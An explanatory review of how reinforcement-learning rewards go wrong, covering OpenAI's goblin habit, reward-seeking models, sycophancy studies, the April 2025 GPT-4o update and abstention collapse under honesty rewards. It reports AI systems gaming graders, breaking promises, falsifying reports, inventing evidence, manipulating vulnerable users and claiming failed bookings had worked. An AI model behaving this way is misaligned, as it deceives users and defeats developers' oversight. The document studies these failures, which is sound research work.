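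Gao and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as a closely related problem. An attacker searches for an input that makes a neural network give a wrong output, and researchers have found such inputs for many kinds of networks. Training a policy against a reward model is a similar search, though nobody intends it as an attack. It ends at an adversarial optimum, an answer that scores at or near the maximum because of flaws in the reward.

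The comparison has limits. An attacker often uses the network's gradients to choose a change, whereas PPO and GRPO learn only from the scores of sampled answers, which is a less efficient way to search. But an attacker may need only one bad input, while a trained policy applies the habits it has learned to every new prompt.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a habit of this kind in widely used products. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed several mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked the team to include those words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The team did not find this especially alarming at the time.

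With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and this time the team found a pattern. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT was "Nerdy". Its instructions described a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as a response without that personality.

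The instructions explained some of this, but the team suspected that training had amplified it. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that the team audited. The reward was supposed to measure a playful style, but creature metaphors were an easy way to score well on it.

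Developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. A feedback loop may have strengthened it, since developers reuse some model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Outputs with goblins in them would then teach later models to produce more. The team found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

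OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with that personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The case is good evidence that a reward for a narrow quality can give high scores to a habit nobody intended, and that the habit can spread to situations where the reward wasn't applied. The evidence for how it spread is weaker, because it rests mainly on two rates rising together. OpenAI also gives no measure of answer quality during training, so the case doesn't show whether quality peaked and then declined. An occasional mention of a goblin does little harm and is easy to count, but a habit of slightly overstating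 the evidence would be much harder to notice.

### Policies that aim at the grader

In the goblin case, the policy needed no information about how its training worked. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but more recent models sometimes reason about how their answers will be scored.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, study a broader tendency they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking policy represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and adjusts its behaviour to what it has learned the grader rewards. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they describe a user who asks for a random odd number, with a stray block of data next to the request that shows a grader rewarding even numbers. The model reasons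 about the grader and answers 4.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. A model can learn to skip difficult software tests as a narrow habit, without representing a grader. A reward-seeker can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, so ordinary tests can't detect it. Reward-seeking becomes visible only when what the grader rewards differs from what the developer wants.

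To create such a conflict, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. They put the information into training because a model might treat a statement in its prompt as a test or disbelieve it. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows how much the grader's preferences affect the policy.

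They applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it needs the tool to complete the task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
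|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it had learned the opposite. A developer who tested it only with a grader that rewarded honesty would have seen an improvement. The effect also appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

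On 14 coding evaluations with neutral choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, the late checkpoints again followed the grader's preferences more than the early ones did. Preferences between other authorities changed much less. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model similarly came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training went on.

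Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, but changed Kimi K2.5 far less. These findings don't show how often released products behave this way, since the o3 checkpoints had no safety training and the tests forced a conflict on them. The size of the trend also varied between evaluations.

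Reward-seeking matters for narrow objectives because a reward-seeking policy doesn't have to find each flaw by sampling. If it has information about what the scorer favours, it may exploit a flaw it was never rewarded for exploiting. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a test model that does this. They first trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on synthetic documents that described 52 biases of reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models favour answers that recommend films or write numbers with needless decimal places.

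They then used DPO, which trains directly on comparisons, to favour answers that exploited these biases. They held out five biases by removing every example in which one of them applied. After training, the model exploited the held-out biases more often too. When asked about its hidden goal, it mentioned that July has 31.0 days. Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers did not generalise to the held-out biases.

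The developers created this tendency on purpose, and the documents had already exposed the model to descriptions of the held-out biases. This result therefore shows what a policy can do with information about its scorer, but not how often ordinary training produces such a policy.

### Whether training reaches the bad answers

The theorems establish that high-scoring bad answers or policies exist, but these do no damage if training never reaches them. Developers start from a model that already gives mostly sensible answers and stop after a limited amount of optimisation.

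Both facts offer real protection. Suppose a terrible answer has the highest score for some prompt, but the initial policy would give it only once in 10³⁰ tries. A billion samples would almost certainly not include it, so reinforcement learning could not reinforce it. A limit on the KL distance also restricts how likely the answer can become. A policy 10 nats from the initial one could give this answer at most about 15% of the time, even if the whole distance came from making that answer more likely.

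Sampling gives less protection if a gradual path leads to the bad answer. Suppose the policy makes each of 30 small changes one time in ten, and each change raises the score a little. An answer with all 30 is again a one-in-10³⁰ event at the start. But the first change appears in about one sample in ten, and once training has made it common, the second is just as easy to find. The answer's initial rarity therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent training from reaching it. A strict KL limit or an early stop would still prevent the policy from always giving that answer, because doing so requires moving 69 nats.

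Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. But in tasks such as summarisation, quality declines at about 10 nats of KL divergence from the starting model, which shows that ordinary training can reach some of the bad answers. A policy that can infer what its scorer rewards may also reach them in fewer steps.

The flaws most likely to grow are therefore those that ordinary answers already show in a mild form and that earn a little more reward at each step. An answer that agrees with the user slightly too readily is usually much closer to what the initial model would write than gibberish with an extremely high score is.

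## Rewarding helpfulness: agreement, flattery and length

A developer who rewards helpfulness usually rewards the opinion of someone who has just read the answer, such as a paid rater comparing two replies or a user clicking a thumbs-up button. That person doesn't yet know whether the answer will help, so they judge it by how it reads. Agreement, praise, length, tidy formatting and a confident tone can all make an answer feel more helpful, and sometimes they do make it more helpful. When they don't, the reward can produce sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear even if it is inaccurate or against their interests.

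### From a slight preference to a habit

A reward model learns any cue that predicts which reply raters choose. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such cues in Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression fitted to these features correctly predicted the rater's choice on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

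With everything else equal, a single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by up to about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chances but ranked lower, with an authoritative tone and empathy in between.

Optimisation magnifies even a small preference for agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 56% of the time, six points above chance, when two replies are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing reply's score is then higher by log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.24/β). If the initial policy agreed with a mistaken user 10% of the time, the trained one would do so 55% of the time at β = 0.1 and 93% of the time at β = 0.05.

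Length can also be a cue. The reward models in OpenAI's summarisation project were biased towards longer summaries. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a policy trained on a reward model of Stack Exchange upvotes wrote long answers of lower quality. The paper also cites studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were verbose or assertive. Good structure was one of the 23 features in the Anthropic data, but it predicted choices less well than agreement did. A developer can penalise length by counting words, but unwarranted agreement is much harder to detect automatically.

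### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues first measured sycophancy in five 2023 assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by as much as 27% (for Llama 2). When a user credited a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, Claude 2 analysed it as Plath's, although it could identify the author if asked. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

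The team then optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Best-of-n with up to 32 samples reduced two kinds of sycophancy: adopting the user's wrong answer and repeating the user's misattribution of a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such misattributions and to give biased feedback. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed to it.

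A reward model can still be flawed even if best-of-n sampling against it reduces sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers in front of the dialogue that the same reward model scored. Best-of-n sampling with this change gave consistently less sycophantic answers than sampling without it, so the original scorer had reduced sycophancy less than was possible.

They also tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and the reward model scored several replies. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions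 became harder.

Selecting from many replies did not remove this weakness. The team prompted a model to write sycophantic replies and used Claude 2's reward model to select the best of 4,096. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the scorer always preferred the truth. Claude 2's reward model therefore discouraged sycophancy overall, but too weakly to eliminate it and with exceptions that training could exploit.

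### When preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes a model agree more with false beliefs. Take a prompt that contains such a belief, and let A be 1 if an answer endorses it and 0 if the answer corrects it. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β,

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

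with the covariance and the average both taken over the initial policy's answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among corrections. Under weak optimisation (a large β), this reduces to comparing the two groups' average rewards. The change is also close to zero if the initial policy almost never endorses the belief, unless β is very small.

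The direction can reverse as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose the initial policy corrects the user half the time, agrees in a polished way a quarter of the time, and flatters crudely a quarter of the time. Raters prefer the polished agreement to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the crude flattery to the correction 20% of the time. If the correction has a Bradley–Terry score of 0, the polished agreement scores 0.41 and the crude flattery scores −1.39.

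| KL penalty β | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | 50% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

Agreeing answers have a lower average reward, so light optimisation makes the model a little less sycophantic, mainly by removing crude flattery. Stronger optimisation then moves probability to polished agreement. A developer who tested the model at β = 1 would conclude that training reduces sycophancy. This is one possible reason misattributions fell under best-of-32, which moves a policy only 2.5 nats, and rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

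Shapira and colleagues tested how common such rewards are, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

As this difference predicted, increasing n in best-of-n sampling made the model agree more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average and less often on the others. A PPO-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic overall than the version with only supervised fine-tuning. The 30–40% figure depends on replies written to instructions, and a model answering normally would produce a different mix.

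Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They didn't test this, but it would apply to every user who clicks a thumbs-up button, because they are rating answers to their own prompts.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Raters who try hard to judge accuracy can still reward answers that only look accurate. Wen and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two options and argued for its choice. They used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and the other trained on judgements of answers to this task. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter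 coding model, rewarding it if its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem.

The team hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. They had three minutes per answer or ten per program, were paid more for correct judgements, and didn't know whether the model had produced the output before or after the training. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after the training.

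| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

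The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong options. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests they wrote themselves, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full test set, while the untrained model's attempt, which evaluators had recognised as wrong, passed 58.3%.

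When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was responsible rather than PPO itself. The evaluators had little time to read such long passages and would presumably have done better with more. But many real ratings come from people who spend a minute or less on an answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

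On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and endorsed what they said. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account followed on 2 May. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own, but believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,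 which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

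The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, a more flattering model scores better in both training and the test. Experts who talked to the model, a less formal check, came closer to detecting the fault.

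OpenAI published no figures and didn't report testing the thumbs signal on its own, so the episode can't show how much that signal contributed or whether answers improved before they got worse, as they do on Gao and colleagues' curves.

### Training on simulated users

An experiment from the previous year had isolated the effect of user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the KTO algorithm, which needs only single ratings rather than comparisons, made well-rated behaviour more likely.

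The conversations covered four situations:

- In therapy-style talks, users described an urge such as drug use and rated the model highly for supporting it. The model learned to encourage them.
- In travel bookings, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked.
- Users who were undecided about a harmful step, such as trying a first cigarette, gave good ratings later if they took it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
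- Users asked political questions that revealed their views. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

The model behaved well at the start because of its earlier safety training, except in some cases in the third situation. The harmful habits appeared within a few rounds.

Most real users wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with only a minority who would. These users' background information suggested they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave everyone else sound advice. Encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%, so a model that can tell the two groups apart gets the highest average rating.

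Such behaviour would barely show up in averages over all users. Standard tests also failed to detect it. On two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were vulnerable the difference disappeared.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Adding conventional safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training mix, reduced the harm only slightly but made the models look better on the benchmarks. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

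The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, and Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results. The experiment does not estimate how often this happens with real feedback, because the team wrote the prompts that determined which answers the simulated users liked. The model also saw background information about each user, which a chatbot with memory might have but a model rated by anonymous contractors would not.

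### How much comes from preference training

These results support the idea that ratings can cause sycophancy, but they don't show that ratings are its main source. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested the idea on three sets of human comparisons. It distinguished agreement in general from inappropriate agreement, which is endorsing something that needs correction or qualification. A language model judged how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim was valid.

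| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was small and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a true fact. The datasets differed when the user was wrong. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Community Alignment's raters, who took part in a five-country study of diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

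Their figures weaken that claim, but a small preference in the data can still have a large effect on a heavily optimised policy. Excluding ties, raters of the Anthropic data chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, compared with 56% in the earlier calculation. A reward model may also learn to favour agreement from many examples with valid claims, and then favour it when the claims are invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't train a model on the comparisons to test it.

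They did train one on ratings from a language model. They searched for values likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write grading instructions for each. Some instructions explicitly rewarded agreement, including the one for social harmony, which favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with instructions that emphasised the value and 36.9% with instructions that emphasised its opposite. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10. Still, three points is a modest effect given that the team had selected these values to produce it, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

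Some sycophancy appears before any preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have learned only to predict text, to the released assistants. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before a multiple-choice question. In another, the model answered first and the user then objected.

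The first test needs careful interpretation because a model changes its answer only if the claim shifts the log-odds by more than that answer's initial lead. If a model gives the right option a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, the lead is log(80/10), or 2.1. A claim that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 wouldn't change that answer, but it would overturn a lead of 1. Post-training made the leads two to twenty times larger, so the assistants changed their answers less often than the base models even though they gave the claim no less weight.

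Every base model showed deference, measured by the shift in its answers. Base models gave more weight to a professor's claim than to a claim from a stranger described as usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons in five model families and four datasets, the base model and the released assistant agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Some of the shift isn't deference, since merely mentioning an option made the models more likely to choose it.

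The base models mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model, however firmly it had held them. The released assistants gave up over half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

Preference training can't fully explain this either. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave way most, and preference training with DPO then reduced the behaviour. In the OLMo 2 family, the behaviour grew at every training stage. However, the fine-tuning examples may come from models trained on preferences. Yao and colleagues studied mainly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

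### Whether users want it

Sycophancy also varies widely between newer models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all have successors now. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, with some Claude models near zero, so a commercial chatbot doesn't have to be sycophantic on tests like these. The average rate was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini.

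In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conduct, where there is often no fact to check. The 11 models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only cases in which the community had ruled against the poster. The community's verdict isn't necessarily correct, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

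In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues measured how such replies affect people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. Whether the reply was warm or neutral in style made no significant difference, nor did telling participants that it came from a person.

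Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Users therefore want some sycophancy, at least when they give the rating. This is a different problem from the mistakes made by Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who wanted to find the correct answer and might have changed their verdict after a longer look. Someone who likes hearing that they were right in an argument may have reported their preference accurately.

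A larger reward model or more comparisons would then predict the wrong thing more accurately. If users' approval is the gold reward, a flattering reply they approve of counts as good. Penalising all agreement would be too crude, because much of the agreement that raters preferred in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data was with users who were right.

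## Rewarding honesty: abstention, hedging and oversharing

One response to sycophancy is to reward honesty instead of approval. But developers can't score honesty directly, so they have to choose a proxy. Penalising false statements can teach a model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know, or to say it every time. Rewarding true disclosures should, in theory, produce answers crowded with caveats. If the reward goes to answers that merely look honest, a model may learn to hide its misconduct.

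### When a guess pays

Training on factual questions usually rewards a correct answer and gives nothing otherwise. "I don't know" then earns the same as a wrong answer, so the model loses no reward by guessing. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *TruthRL* that reinforcement learning with this kind of reward almost eliminated abstention (declining to answer) in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

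Their alternative gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the model's chance of being right, then

expected reward for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p, the probability of being correct, is above one half. More generally, if a wrong answer loses w points, the expected score for answering is p − w(1 − p), which is positive when p > w/(1 + w). A penalty of 9 points puts the threshold at 90%. The usual reward has no penalty for wrong answers, so the threshold is zero, which encourages guessing.

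Hedged answers such as "Probably Lyon, but it could be Marseille" complicate this because they are neither plain answers nor abstentions. Suppose the grader counts such a reply as correct one time in five and as an abstention otherwise. Hedging then earns 0.2 on average and is never penalised, so a plain answer is better only when 2p − 1 exceeds 0.2. A model that maximised this reward would hedge whenever it was less than 60% sure.

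Wei and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, which compares each answer with other answers to the same question. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.75, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and becomes more likely. With four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is +0.25 and each abstention gets an advantage of −0.30. Training therefore favours abstention when a group has more wrong answers than correct ones, which is the same threshold of one half.

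On CRAG, a set of factual questions that the model answered using retrieved documents, the method cut Llama 3.1's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. When errors and abstentions earned the same reward, correct answers rose further, to 60.3%, but 39.5% of answers were wrong.

The trained models could also abstain very often. On the hardest of the four benchmarks, without retrieved documents, the Qwen2.5 model abstained on 91% of questions. Most of these abstentions were justified, since the model had answered only 7.9% of the questions correctly before training, but that share fell to 3.6% afterwards.

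### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the same reward to the same two models and found that it pushed them towards abstaining on every question. (The first author is Cheng Gao, not the Leo Gao of the scaling study.) The table compares the two teams' results for Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The last column is the average score under the +1/0/−1 rule, multiplied by 100.

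| Experiment and reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, before training | 43.9% | 6.9% | 49.2% | −5.3 |
| TruthRL, +1/0/−1 | 43.8% | 25.3% | 30.9% | 12.9 |
| KARL, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| KARL, +1/0/−1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL, errors and abstentions score 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| KARL, its own method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

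In the KARL experiment, the +1/0/−1 reward produced a model that abstained on more than half the questions. The model scored well under that reward because its wrong answers fell by 43.8 points, while its correct answers fell by 3.8.

Other results are harder to defend. On biomedical questions, which were not part of the training, the share that the same model answered correctly fell from 55.8% to 39.0%. On a set of reasoning problems, it fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. When the team used a batch size of 64, the smallest it tried, the model soon abstained on every question.

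The KARL team traces this "abstention trap" to the groups of responses that GRPO compares. Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If an abstention earns more reward than a wrong answer, it always has a positive advantage in such a group. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has learned to answer better. Once it abstains every time, all the rewards in a group are equal, so it learns nothing more from them.

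Their own method changes the reward depending on whether any answer in a question's group is correct. If at least one is, the method treats the question as within the model's knowledge, and abstaining is penalised as much as a wrong answer. If none is, abstaining earns +1. In the first stage of training, half the data instead use a reward that gives 0 for both errors and abstentions, so groups without a correct answer don't push the model towards abstaining. The second stage applies the group-dependent reward to all the data. When the first stage used only the simpler reward, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because there were no abstentions left to reinforce.

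This method also lowers the standard for answering. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, eight attempts will include at least one correct answer 83% of the time, so training will usually punish it for abstaining. The +1/0/−1 reward, which penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a correct one, would favour abstaining. That helps explain the Qwen2.5 results on Natural Questions, where the model trained with KARL gave more correct answers than the one trained with the +1/0/−1 reward (26.3% against 11.9%) but also more wrong ones (24.2% against 5.1%). Under the +1/0/−1 rule, the more cautious model scored higher, 6.8 to 2.1. A developer who prefers the KARL model is in effect giving wrong answers less weight than correct ones.

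### Why the model stays silent

A model that always abstains earns 0, which is less than it would earn by answering only the questions it knows. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why training may still get stuck at always abstaining.

Let P be the probability that the model answers a given question, and let m be the average reward when it does. Its expected reward is then P × m. If training adjusts the log-odds of answering, a small change in the log-odds alters the expected reward in proportion to

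P(1 − P) × m

The factor in front of m is 0.25 at P = 0.5 and about 0.001 at P = 0.001. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no signal to start again, even on questions where answering would increase its reward.

The KL penalty, which is supposed to keep the policy close to where it started, doesn't prevent this. Che and colleagues show that its pull on the log-odds contains the same factor P(1 − P), so it fades along with the reward signal. The total penalty for always abstaining is also limited. If the initial model answers 88% of the time, a model that always abstains is log(1/0.12), or 2.1 nats, away from it. With a typical penalty strength of 0.01, that subtracts only 0.02 points of reward. If the initial model was right 30% of the time, its answers were losing 0.35 points per question on average, so always abstaining is a clear improvement.

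The average reward during training therefore rises towards zero as the model stops answering. A developer who watched only this average would think training was going well.

According to their theory, a collapse requires all of these conditions:

- Answering every question in the training mix would lose points on average.
- The questions share the internal signal that governs whether the model answers, so that losses on hard questions also discourage answers to easy ones.
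- Abstaining is one of the actions that training rewards.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of its questions and 20% of the time on the hard half. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and abstaining earns 0, answering earns an average of +0.8 on easy questions and −0.6 on hard ones. The overall average is positive, so the theory predicts no collapse into abstention. If an error loses 4.5 points instead, answering earns +0.45 on easy questions and −3.4 on hard ones. The model should still answer the easy half, but answering everything now loses about 1.5 points per question on average. If training could adjust the model's behaviour on each question separately, the model would learn to answer the easy ones and skip the rest. Because all the questions share one network, losses on the hard half can make the model abstain on the easy half too.

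Che and colleagues tested this on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a training mix designed to meet the first condition. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the team forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control experiment that only removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that losses on hard questions caused the model to stop answering easy ones.

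A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10. The model answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps, then began answering many of them again. The collapse therefore isn't always permanent, but few developers would keep training for that long.

When answers have become rare, GRPO removes the effect of the penalty's size. In a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. While answers remain rare, training therefore pushes the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer set the penalty to require 90% confidence.

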